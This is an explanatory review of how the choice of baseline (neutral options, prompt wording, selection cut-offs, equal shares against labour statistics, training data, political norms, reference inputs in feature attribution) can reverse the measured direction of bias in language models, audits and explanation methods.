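Across the ten models in the main analysis, the two formats differed more often in the size of the gap than in its direction. Religion was one exception. When asked about one person at a time, the models tended to rate Muslims as more likely to have written toxic sentences, but when they had to choose between a Muslim and a Christian, most models chose the Christian more often.

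Given the option "Prefer not to answer", Llama chose it in 92% of the comparative decisions about matters like transplants. Measured over all its answers, the gap in favour of women could therefore be at most 8 points, compared with 77 in the forced choice. Marcuzzi and colleagues leave out the refusals and report a gap of 33 points. They describe the effect of the neutral option on the remaining answers as marginal, but in these decisions the gap rose by more than 5 points in two of the ten models and fell by more than 5 in four.

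Counting refusals shows how often a preference affects anyone, while excluding them shows which way the model leans when it does choose. Chen and Xiao's selection ratio of 0.39 for minority résumés likewise applies only when the models could not declare a tie.

In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) found that small changes to a prompt can also reverse the measured direction of gender bias. They added the words "Gender Bias Test:" to the start of each prompt in an existing test, which asks a model to choose between women and men, for instance by saying which group prefers a subject of study. They ran the test on Flan-T5, an older family of Google models. A score of 0 means no preference.

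| Version of Flan-T5 | Original prompt | With "Gender Bias Test:" |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Large | 0.42 | -0.10 |
| XL | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| XXL | 0.80 | 0.19 |

All four scores fell, but only the Large version's score changed sign. It also changed sign on a second set of questions, from 0.35 to -0.14. The added words tell the model what the test is for, so they are not a placebo edit. The result shows that a score from an obvious bias test may not apply to ordinary use.

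In their main experiment, Gao and Kreiss asked six other models to continue texts about people with features such as long hair or a moustache. Mentioning gender or adding instructions generally made the models use "they" more and "he" less. The answer options may have contributed to this, because in the multiple-choice prompts that Gao and Kreiss list, "They" replaces "She" as an option when the prompt mentions gender.

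They also found that counting a model's choices made the shifts look larger than measuring its probabilities. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 52% and "she" 48%, and a new prompt reverses the two. Each probability moves by only 4 points, but if the model always writes the likelier word, its answers change from all "he" to all "she".

### How the strength of the applications can reverse the sign

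A yes-or-no decision has a similar problem, because it uses a cut-off to turn an underlying score into an answer. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed in 1993 that the cut-off can make the results of an audit of employers misleading, even when both groups have identical applications and the same average ability.

Their argument starts from the fact that an application never states everything an employer cares about. Let $x$ be the quality that the application shows and $u$ the part it leaves out, such as reliability. The employer offers an interview if $x + u$ is above a cut-off $c$. If $u$ follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the share of applicants who pass is

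$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-c}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose two groups have the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 2.

| Quality of the application | Pass rate, spread of 1 | Pass rate, spread of 2 | Score for the wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit below the cut-off | 16% | 31% | +15 |
| At the cut-off | 50% | 50% | 0 |
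| 1 unit above the cut-off | 84% | 69% | -15 |

Someone with a weak application needs unusually good hidden qualities to pass, and these are more common in the group with the wider spread. Someone with a strong application only needs to avoid unusually bad ones, which are also more common in that group. An auditor who sends out weak applications will therefore conclude that the employer favours the group with the wider spread, and one who sends out strong applications will conclude that it favours the other group. With equal numbers of weak and strong applications, both groups would pass 50% of the time and the score would be 0.

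The gaps in the table are real for the applicants, who have different chances with identical applications. But they don't show that the employer values one group more on average. They can also hide a penalty. Suppose the employer also deducts half a unit from everyone in the wider group. With the weak application, 23% of that group now pass, which is still more than the 16% in the other group. The audit would report favouritism towards a group that the employer marks down. Heckman (1998) warned in *Detecting Discrimination* that audits can therefore find discrimination where none exists and hide it where it does.

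Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), proposed a correction that uses applications of varying quality. The example with the half-unit deduction shows how it works:

1. Convert each pass rate back into a position on the standard bell curve. For the narrower group, the rates of 16% and 84% become -1 and +1. For the wider group, 23% and 60% become -0.75 and +0.25.
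2. Compare how much the same improvement in quality moves each group. The positions rise by 2 in the narrower group and by 1 in the wider group, so the wider group's spread must be twice as large.
3. Multiply the wider group's positions by 2 to put both groups on the same scale. They become -1.5 and +0.5.
4. Subtract the narrower group's positions. The difference is -0.5 for both applications, which is the deduction.

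Neumark's method assumes a bell curve, a fixed cut-off, and at least one qualification that raises perceived quality equally for both groups. If an employer gives one group more credit than the other for a degree, this can falsely appear in the results as a difference in spread. An audit that varies several qualifications can partly check the assumption of equal credit, because each qualification should imply the same ratio between the two groups' spreads.

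A language model could produce the same pattern if its scores vary more for one group's names. For example, some Black names might raise a score and others lower it, while White names make little difference. This is another possible explanation for the reversal in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, where GPT-3.5-turbo called back most candidates and favoured White names, while Llama-3.1-8B rejected most and favoured Black names. A wider spread of scores for Black names would push the results in these directions even if both groups had the same average score.

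If both groups had the same average score, the bell-curve formula would require the spread of scores for Black names to be about 10% wider than for White names in GPT-3.5-turbo and 47% wider in Llama. A 47% difference is hard to believe when both groups applied to the same jobs with comparable qualifications, so Llama probably scored Black names higher on average.

No published audit of a language model appears to apply Neumark's correction, and the audits by Lukk and by Vohra and Ravikiran do not. The data it requires often exist, because auditors commonly vary education and work history between applications.

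Auditors of language models can also avoid the problem more directly by comparing the groups' average log-odds or ratings, which requires no cut-off. Many models provide probabilities and nearly all can give a rating, whereas an employer reveals only a yes or a no. An auditor who needs yes-or-no decisions can repeat the test with weaker and stronger applications, or tell the model to be more selective, as Karvonen and Marks did in their hiring tests. If the sign of the measured bias changes as the cut-off moves, one possible cause is a difference in spread, which the average log-odds can help confirm.

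## Equal shares, real-world statistics and political balance

Most of the baselines so far have been the model's own results for a different name, wording or set of rivals. When a model invents a character or answers a political question, researchers often compare its output with an external norm instead, such as equal shares for men and women or government employment statistics.

Suppose women hold 80% of the jobs in an occupation, and a model that writes stories about it makes 70% of the characters women. The model leans towards women by 20 percentage points if the baseline is equal shares, but towards men by 10 points if the baseline is the real-world share. The table adds two other models writing about the same occupation.

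| Women among the characters | Against equal shares | Against the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +40 | +10 |
| 70% | +20 | -10 |
| 40% | -10 | -40 |

As with the acceptance rates, the two baselines give opposite signs only when a result falls between them, where the model softens the real imbalance without reversing it. A developer who trains a model to weaken stereotypes should therefore expect the baselines to disagree about the direction of its bias.

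Using equal shares as the baseline implies that a character's job should give no clue to their gender, while using workforce statistics implies that invented people should resemble the actual workforce in a country and year the researcher has to choose. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) note in *Generating the Modal Worker* that people who rarely see anyone like themselves in a profession are less likely to imagine joining it, which is a reason to show more of an under-represented group. They also note that showing a group more often than is realistic can mislead, as when Google's image generator drew people of colour as Nazi soldiers. They measure against US labour statistics but do not treat them as an ideal, because matching them can make existing inequalities seem natural.

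### Training data as the baseline

Researchers can also compare a model's output with its training data, to see whether the model exaggerates the imbalances it learned from. This exaggeration is called bias amplification. Zhao and colleagues introduced the first measure of it in 2017, for software that labels the people and objects in photographs. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, give the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

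$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t}\;\sum_{a:\,P(a\mid t)>1/|A|}\left[\hat P(a\mid t)-P(a\mid t)\right]$$

Here $P(a\mid t)$ is group $a$'s share of the training images that contain object $t$, and $\hat P(a\mid t)$ is its share in the model's predictions. $|A|$ is the number of groups and $|T|$ the number of objects. The measure counts only groups with more than an equal share of an object's images. For example, men appeared in 70% of the training images with keyboards and in 83% of the images where the model predicted a keyboard, so the amplification was 13 points.

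The equal-share cut-off can give the wrong sign. Men appeared in 56% of the training images with ovens, so the measure treated ovens as linked to men. But men appeared in about 71% of all the images, so ovens were actually linked to women. The model strengthened that link by lowering men's share by 10 points, but the measure recorded this as a reduction in bias.

Wang and Russakovsky's directional version compares each group with its share of the whole dataset instead:

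$$\frac{1}{|A||T|}\sum_{a,t} s_{at}\,\Delta_{at}$$

The sign $s_{at}$ is +1 if the group and the object appear together more often than they would by chance, and -1 otherwise. A fall in men's share of oven images would now count as amplification. The change $\Delta_{at}$ has two versions, one for predicting the object from the person's group and one for predicting the group from the object.

The two versions can give opposite results. In images that actually contained a keyboard, the model overpredicted men, labelling the person a man 78% of the time when the true share was 70%. In images that actually showed a man, it underpredicted keyboards, predicting one in 0.20% of cases when the true rate was 0.32%.

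Much of the original amplification came from the model's general tendency to overpredict men, who made up 71.2% of the people but 75.6% of the model's labels. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that these shares matched, the overall score on the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001.

They also tested how much the choice of baseline matters when a sentence has no correct completion. They had FitBERT, a tool based on the language model BERT, fill in pronouns for people in various occupations, then scored the same outputs against several baselines. A positive score means the pronouns were more skewed by occupation than the baseline.

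| Baseline | Amplification score |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of "he" and "she" | +0.137 |
| Pronouns near each occupation in English Wikipedia | +0.037 |
| US labour statistics for 2016 | -0.125 |

FitBERT therefore exaggerates gender differences relative to equal shares but understates them relative to the workforce. It favoured "he" overall, which exaggerated the imbalance in some occupations and reduced it in others. The negative score combines these effects, so it doesn't mean FitBERT is fair.

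*DPA* (2024), which proposes a replacement for the directional score, shows that the score stays at 0 when the training data are balanced, however biased the model is. With two pronouns and equal shares, the gaps for "he" and "she" cancel out, so Wang and Russakovsky presumably adapted the formula to get the 0.137 in the first row.

### When the training examples do not match the prompts

A comparison with training data also depends on which training examples the researcher picks. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) had the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw people in 62 occupations. They measured how much further the share of women was from 50% in the generated pictures than in the training pictures. At first, the model seemed to amplify the imbalance by 12.57 percentage points on average.

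The prompts never mentioned gender, but more than half of the training captions did, especially when the person's gender was unusual for the job. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics and only 30% of male ones. In the engineer example, women appeared in 25% of all the training pictures of engineers, but in only 10% of those whose captions left gender out. The model also drew women 10% of the time, so its amplification is 15 points if the baseline is all the pictures and 0 if it is only those whose captions, like the prompts, left gender out.

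Excluding captions that stated gender lowered the average amplification to 8.66 points. Also selecting only captions worded like the prompts lowered it to 4.35, and using the training captions as prompts lowered it to 0.68. Some of that last drop is automatic, since captions such as "female mechanic" specify the gender to draw. For captions with no stated gender, a small amplification of 2.05 points remained.

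Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training data and the other in the generated pictures, so their average excludes the clearest reversals. They also point out that comparing the pictures with the training data shows what the model did with its examples, while comparing them with real-world statistics shows how far the data and the model together depart from reality.

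### Recent comparisons with the workforce

Companies rarely publish the training data of their leading models, so recent studies mostly use labour statistics as the baseline. Van der Linden and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium generate more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. On average, the models' share of White workers was 31 percentage points below the statistics and their share of Black workers was 9 points below. Their share of Hispanic workers was 17 points above and their share of Asian workers was 12 points above.

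These signs could also change under equal shares. If 75% of workers in an occupation are White and a model makes 44% of its characters White, its score is -31 against the statistics but +19 against equal shares of 25% for each of the four groups.

Part of the White shortfall probably comes from a difference in definitions. The statistics let a Hispanic worker also count as White, whereas the models gave people more than one label much less often. A model that labels the same worker only as Hispanic lowers its White share. This would also help explain why the four differences add up to -11 points instead of 0.

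An average difference can hide exaggeration within occupations, so van der Linden and colleagues also fitted a regression on the log-odds scale. Its intercept shows whether a model over-represents a group in a typical occupation, and its slope shows whether the model exaggerates differences between occupations. With an intercept of zero and a slope of 2, an occupation that is 80% women becomes 94% women, and one that is 20% women becomes 6% women. The two still average 50%, although the model has exaggerated both imbalances.

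For gender, the models mostly picked one gender per occupation and repeated it. If a model always chooses the likelier gender, an occupation that is 80% women becomes 100% women in its output. The model then leans towards women relative to both equal shares and real-world statistics, even though each choice looks reasonable on its own.

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) compared the share of women in stories by ten models with labour statistics and with people's ratings of how masculine or feminine each job seems. Each model wrote 75 stories for each of 106 occupations. GPT-4o's share of women was 19.0 points above the statistics and 24.4 points above the ratings. Every model over-represented women by both standards, and each model's gap was 5.4 points larger against the ratings than against the statistics.

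When Chen and colleagues ranked jobs from most male to most female, all ten models' rankings were closer to the human ratings than to the real-world statistics. The models wrote more women overall but still followed stereotypes about which jobs are most feminine.

Not all models show this excess of women. GPT-2 XL (2019) made 82% of its main characters men. Image generators can also lean towards men. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations, whereas women make up 47.1% of employed Americans.

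### Different norms for different attributes

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used two baselines. They had models from Google's Gemma-2 and Meta's Llama 3 families assign a race, a gender and a level of education to 41 professions. They compared the race and gender assignments with equal shares, but used US labour statistics for education because professions legitimately require different amounts of it, and an equal-shares baseline would penalise a model for giving most physicians a doctorate.

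They measured bias as the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\text{KL} = \sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

where $P(c)$ is the model's share for category $c$ and $R(c)$ is the reference share. The result is 0 when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so it has no direction. The norm can still reverse the verdict on whether a change to the model reduced bias. Suppose a developer lowers the share of women from 80% to 70% in the occupation from the first example:

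| Reference | KL before | KL after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.193 | 0.082 | Less bias |
| Labour statistics | 0 | 0.028 | More bias |

Shan and Mueller switched off parts of the larger Gemma-2 model and reduced its racial bias score for professions by up to 34%. The lower score means its answers moved closer to equal shares, but not necessarily closer to the workforce's actual racial makeup.

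### Political slant

Researchers can look up who works in an occupation, but they have no agreed standard for political slant, as Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledges. Three evaluations from 2025 each used a different reference point.

In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI compared answers with an ideal of objectivity taken from the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political perspectives each. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for faults such as presenting political opinions as the answering model's own or covering one side more fully. The worst scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even OpenAI's reference answers did not score 0, so a low score is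 hard to interpret without knowing what the reference answers scored.

Anthropic compared a model's answers to mirrored requests, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model had treated both sides with similar depth and helpfulness.

These two reference points can conflict. A model that echoes and inflames every user's views, left or right, could do well on Anthropic's main measure by treating mirrored requests alike, but OpenAI's test would penalise both answers. Neither company's main score shows whether a model leans left or right.

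Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used the public's judgment instead. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Both Democrats and Republicans judged nearly all the models to lean left. The table shows the results by company, taken from Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), beside Anthropic's scores.

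| Company | Public's judgment of its models | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most left-leaning | 89% (GPT-5) |
| xAI | Second most left-leaning | 96% (Grok 4) |
| Google | Close to neutral | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The contrast is most striking for xAI, but the public had judged earlier models, so the different baselines may not explain all of it. The public's judgments also differed by party, with Republicans perceiving a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven.

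A grading model's scores also depend on where it places the political centre. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. A grader that does this could also rate a neutral answer as left-leaning. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5 and the two agreed on 92% of pairs, but this agreement doesn't rule out a shared slant.

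### The same answers under two political norms

A dispute over a 2026 test by *The Washington Post* shows how the same answers can seem balanced or left-leaning. The newspaper reported that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on 80% of the test's questions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication in which removing a 30-word limit lowered the share to 62%, and removing the other writing instructions lowered it to 34%. Both changes altered the answers themselves.

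The replication then changed the norm by dropping questions, such as whether the US should conquer territory for resources, on which fewer than 30% of Democrats held the supposed left-wing view or fewer than 30% of Republicans held the supposed right-wing one. The left-only share fell to 15.8%, and 81.1% of the remaining answers gave arguments from both sides. But when grading models looked for any preference between the sides, they found at least a slight leftward one in 72.6% of answers. GPT-5.5 therefore looks mostly balanced if neutrality means presenting both sides, but left-leaning if it means preferring neither.

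Presenting both sides equally resembles the equal-shares norm. Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) uses to assess articles, is closer to the statistical norm because it calls for covering significant viewpoints in proportion. Suppose one of two views deserves 80% of the space under that policy and an article gives it 70%. The article favours that view by 20 percentage points compared with equal space, but disfavours it by 10 compared with proportional space.

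The political centre also differs between countries. The LessWrong post notes that support for publicly funded healthcare seems left-wing in the United States, while many conservatives in other English-speaking countries accept it. An answer supporting it could therefore be left of centre by an American standard and near the centre by a British one.

*Large Means Left* (2025) tested models on a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties and found that "neutral" answers tended to align with particular parties instead of the centre.

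Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found a larger shift between two Swiss tests. On a questionnaire about policy proposals, eight leading models agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party The Centre. When the models voted on 48 real referendums, they agreed with The Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. The questions and the answer scale changed along with the benchmark, so the shift isn't purely an effect of the baseline.

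Barmettler favors the explanation that left-wing parties recommended change more often and some models tended to reject change. Grok 4.20 voted yes in only 3 of the 48 referendums. It rejected 91% of the proposals that would have moved policy to the left and 94% of those that would have moved it to the right. How often it agreed with each party therefore depended mainly on how often that party recommended a no vote.

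## The baseline input in feature attribution

A bias score describes how a model treats a group. Attribution methods use a similar subtraction to find how much each input feature raised or lowered the output for a single decision. A lender might use one to check whether an applicant's sex contributed to a rejection. The method compares the applicant with a baseline input, such as a row of zeros or an average applicant, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the applicant's sex seems to have helped, harmed or made no difference.

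Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for an input $x$ with $n$ features, and let $x'$ be the baseline input. Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves all the features together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values. Along the way it measures the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each feature. The attribution of feature $i$ is its average gradient multiplied by the total change in the feature:

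$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, a program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 calls to the network.

The gradient at the actual input can miss a feature's contribution. Suppose a credit score rises by 1 point as income goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. For an applicant with an income of 2, the gradient is zero, so income would seem irrelevant. With a baseline income of 0, integrated gradients also covers the part of the path where the score rises, so it attributes 1 point to income.

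Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's payoff among its members. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe a version for models called baseline Shapley. It switches the features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values. A feature's attribution is the change in output when it switches, averaged over every possible order:

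$$A_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[f\big(x_{S\cup\{i\}};\,x'\big) - f\big(x_S;\,x'\big)\Big]$$

$N$ is the set of all features and $S$ is the set that has already switched. The term $f(x_S;\,x')$ is the output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so programs usually sample orders when there are many features.

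Both methods obey a rule called completeness:

$$\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that this rule gives an attribution's size and sign their meaning. If an applicant scores 60, the attributions add up to +10 when the baseline applicant scores 50 and to -10 when the baseline applicant scores 70.

Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients often agree. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that they give identical results when the model adds up a separate smooth effect for each feature or only multiplies the features together. They can differ in other cases. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two amounts, one based on income and one on collateral, and an applicant qualifies for 1 by income and 3 by collateral. With a baseline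 of 0 for both, integrated gradients gives income all the credit for the loan of 1, because the income amount is smaller all along the path from the baseline. Baseline Shapley gives each feature half, because neither can raise the loan while the other is 0.

Mathematicians have proved that each method is the only one with a certain set of desirable properties. Each proof starts from a fixed baseline, so it doesn't help anyone choose one.

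### How one feature's attribution changes sign

In a linear model, the output is a constant plus each feature multiplied by its weight $w_i$. The gradient is then $w_i$ at every point, and switching a feature has the same effect in any order, so both methods give

$$A_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Suppose a credit score rises by 0.1 points per year of age. For a 40-year-old, age contributes 0.1 × (40 - 30) = +1 point if the baseline applicant is 30, and 0.1 × (40 - 50) = -1 point if the baseline applicant is 50. The sign flips when the applicant's value lies between the two baseline values, just as a group's bias score flips when its result lies between two baselines. The gap between applicants also stays the same whichever baseline is used, so a 40-year-old's attribution for age is always 1.5 points higher than a 25-year-old's.

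The sign of an attribution depends on both the direction of the feature's effect and whether the applicant's value is above or below the baseline. A negative attribution for age could mean that the model's score falls with age and the applicant is older than the baseline, or that the score rises with age and the applicant is younger.

Many datasets record sex as 0 or 1. If its weight is $w$, the attributions are:

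| Baseline value for sex | Person coded 0 | Person coded 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $w$ |
| 1 | $-w$ | 0 |
| 0.3, the average when 30% of applicants are coded 1 | $-0.3w$ | $0.7w$ |

Suppose men are coded as 0 and women as 1, and the model deducts 2 points from every woman, so $w = -2$. With a baseline of 0, a woman's attribution for sex is -2 and a man's is 0. With a baseline of 1, a man's is +2 and a woman's is 0. The attribution is always 0 for the group whose code matches the baseline. A rejected woman who received the second explanation would be told that her sex had no effect on her score, although she would have scored 2 points higher as a man.

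This can happen without anyone deciding on a reference group. Many programs use zeros as the default baseline, so the reference group is whichever group the person coding the data labeled 0. Izzo and colleagues note that with this baseline, a yes-or-no feature with a value of 0 always gets an attribution of zero. If a later step in the software rescales each feature to average zero, the same baseline represents the average applicant, and the woman's attribution becomes -1.4.

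### When features interact

Changing the baseline can also move credit from one feature to another, even if the baseline output stays the same. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the model $f = x_1 x_2$ with the input (1, 1), which gives an output of 1.

From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients follows the path $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient for $x_1$ is the current value of $x_2$, which is $\alpha$, so

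$$A_1 = (1-0)\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The same holds for $x_2$, so the attributions are (1/2, 1/2). From the baseline (1, 0), $x_1$ never changes, so the attributions are (0, 1). Both baselines have an output of 0, and both sets of attributions add up to 1.

This matters for bias because a model may penalise a combination of features. Suppose it deducts 1 point only from women with a gap in their employment history. The table shows the feature attributions for the score of a woman with a gap.

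| Baseline applicant | Attribution to sex | Attribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Man without a gap | -1/2 | -1/2 |
| Man with a gap | -1 | 0 |
| Woman without a gap | 0 | -1 |

Comparing her with a man who has the same gap attributes the lost point to her sex, while comparing her with a woman who has no gap attributes it to the gap. An employer who wanted to avoid a finding of sex discrimination could truthfully report the last row.

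Interactions can also reverse a sign. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, give the example

$$f = w\,(x_1 - 2)(x_2 - 3)$$

with the input (3, 4), whose output is $w$. From the baseline (2, 3), where the output is 0, each feature gets $+0.5w$. From the baseline (1, 1), the output starts at $2w$. Switching $x_1$ first lowers it by $4w$, and switching $x_1$ second raises it by $2w$, so the average for $x_1$ is $-w$. The average for $x_2$ is 0. In this example $x_1$ increased from its baseline value both times, but its attribution changed from positive to negative because its effect depends on the value of $x_2$.

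### Probability or log-odds

An attribution, like a bias score measured from an average, can have opposite signs on different scales. Suppose a model predicts loan approval from income alone. The baseline is the average output for two real applicants, whose approval probabilities are 50% and 90%, and a third applicant has a probability of 72%. The third applicant's income has a positive attribution on the probability scale, where the baseline is 70%, but a negative one on the log-odds scale, where the baseline is equivalent to 75%.

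| Scale | Third applicant | Average of the two baseline applicants | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 72% | 70% | +2 points |
| Log-odds | 0.94 | 1.10 | -0.15 |

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, prove a more general version of this result for logistic regression, which adds up the features' effects on the log-odds. They take two independent features and an applicant who is average on both. Both attributions are zero when the output is the log-odds. But if the applicant's approval probability is above 50%, both are positive when the output is the probability or the final yes or no. A feature slightly below its average can therefore have a negative attribution in log-odds and a positive one in probability.

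The reversal in a feature's sign between the log-odds and probability scales comes from averaging over several baseline applicants. With a single baseline applicant, a logistic regression without interactions gives each feature the same sign on both scales, because anything that raises the log-odds also raises the probability.

### The search for a neutral input

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted the baseline to represent the absence of a cause. They thought most networks have a natural baseline with a neutral prediction, such as a black image for a network that recognises objects. For text, they suggested replacing each word's embedding with zeros. They also recommended checking that the network's output for the baseline is close to zero, because the attributions then add up to roughly the output for the input being explained, and a reader can ignore the baseline.

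A baseline of zero works less well for data about people. Every applicant has an age and a sex, so zero can't represent the absence of either. An age of 0 describes a newborn baby, and a 0 for sex describes a man or a woman, depending on the coding. The meaning of zero also depends on the unit of measurement. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that an attribution should be the same whether a model receives temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Both methods meet this requirement if the baseline is converted too, but a default of zero means the freezing point of water in Celsius and about -18°C in Fahrenheit.

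Even for images, a black baseline is not neutral. A black pixel has the same value in the picture as in the baseline, so its attribution is zero, even if it belongs to the black beetle that the network has just recognised. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee examined this problem in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020). They compared several alternatives, and each had drawbacks of its own:

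- A blurred copy of the picture removes fine detail but keeps the broad shapes and colours, so it still contains information about the object.
- Random noise avoids favouring one colour, but it looks nothing like the pictures that the network learned from.
- The most different possible picture guarantees that every pixel can get credit, but each input then has its own baseline.

Researchers have found no baseline that is best for every purpose. Masking words in a text has a similar problem, because the mask itself may affect the model.

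Ren and colleagues tried to measure how well a baseline removes information. Image classifiers often respond to combinations of features, such as a forehead, eyes and beak that together indicate a bird's head. A good replacement for the forehead should remove the effect of this combination without creating a new one, as a black patch might if it resembled some other object. The table shows how much of the combined effects remained or newly appeared after masking, so lower values are better.

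| Replacement value | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values likely in context | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned by their method | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Zero was by far the worst baseline for the digits but better than the average or a blur for the photographs, which is good evidence against a universal default. The last row is weaker evidence for the learned baselines, because Ren and colleagues designed them to reduce the kind of effect the table measures.

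The drawback of an average input is that it may not match any real person. Suppose half of all applicants have the values (0, 0) and half have (1, 1), and the model is $x_1 x_2$. The average applicant is (0.5, 0.5), which gives an output of 0.25, but the average output of the real applicants is 0.5. For an applicant with (1, 1), the attributions add up to 0.75 if the baseline is the average applicant's output and 0.5 if it is the average output. Replacing activity inside a network with its average causes similar problems.

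In climate science, several baselines can be reasonable. In *Carefully Choose the Baseline* (2023), Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff trained a network to estimate the average global temperature from a map of temperatures in a simulated year. Different baselines produced substantially different attributions, and they concluded that each baseline helps answer a different scientific question. For example, suppose a polar region has warmed from -13°C to -10°C, and the network's estimate rises by 0.01 degrees for each degree of warming there. The region contributes -0.10 degrees relative to a baseline of 0°C, because it is cold, and +0.03 degrees relative to its own past climate, because it has warmed.

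### Real people as the baseline

Researchers can use a sample of real cases as the baseline instead of a single neutral input. Erion and colleagues proposed expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. Shapley values can also use a sample of baselines. In both methods, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for the sample.

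Every baseline is then realistic, but the result depends on who is in the sample. In the linear model that deducts 2 points from women, a woman's attribution for sex is -1.4 if 30% of the sample are women and -0.2 if 90% are. Averaging can also hide opposite effects. If half of the sample are 30 years old and half are 50, a 40-year-old's attribution for age is 0, although age raised the score compared with one half and lowered it compared with the other.

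Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show how much the sample can matter in a fairness audit. They imagine a moving company that hires every man and no woman, regardless of ability. Of its applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. The table explains why its model gave a score of 1 to a man who lifts well. The first three rows are their results for existing methods, and the last follows directly from the model.

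| Source of the baseline values | Attribution to being male | Attribution to lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who share his known features | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All applicants | 0.10 | 0 |
| Every combination of features, equally weighted | 0.50 | 0 |
| A woman | 1 | 0 |

When the baseline is all applicants, being male gets an attribution of only 0.10, because 90% of applicants are men and the average score is 0.9. So a company with few female applicants can seem to rely little on sex even if it rejects every woman.

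If a company hires only men who lift well, being male and lifting well are equally necessary. But with all applicants as the baseline, being male gets an attribution of 0.05 and lifting well gets 0.45, because a quality that most of the sample shares gets little credit.

The approach in the first row, which SHAP originally used, can also give credit to features that the model ignores. It fills in unknown features with values that are plausible given the known ones. Every good lifter in the data is a man, so knowing that someone lifts well reveals that the model will hire him, and lifting gets half of the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a diabetes model that used only 3 of 10 features, where the other 7 still received attributions.

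Researchers disagree about whether an attribution method should give a non-zero value to a feature the model doesn't use. Defenders of methods that do so point out that the alternative mixes features from different people and can produce impossible combinations, such as a toddler with a mortgage, for which the model's output means little. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses sex needs a method that gives unused features zero attribution. Otherwise, a non-zero attribution may show only that sex is associated with the model's outputs.

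Merrick and Taly conclude that people should choose comparison cases to suit the question, as they do in everyday explanations. They also calculate a separate attribution for each comparison case, which reveals effects that cancel out in the average and lets them compute confidence intervals.

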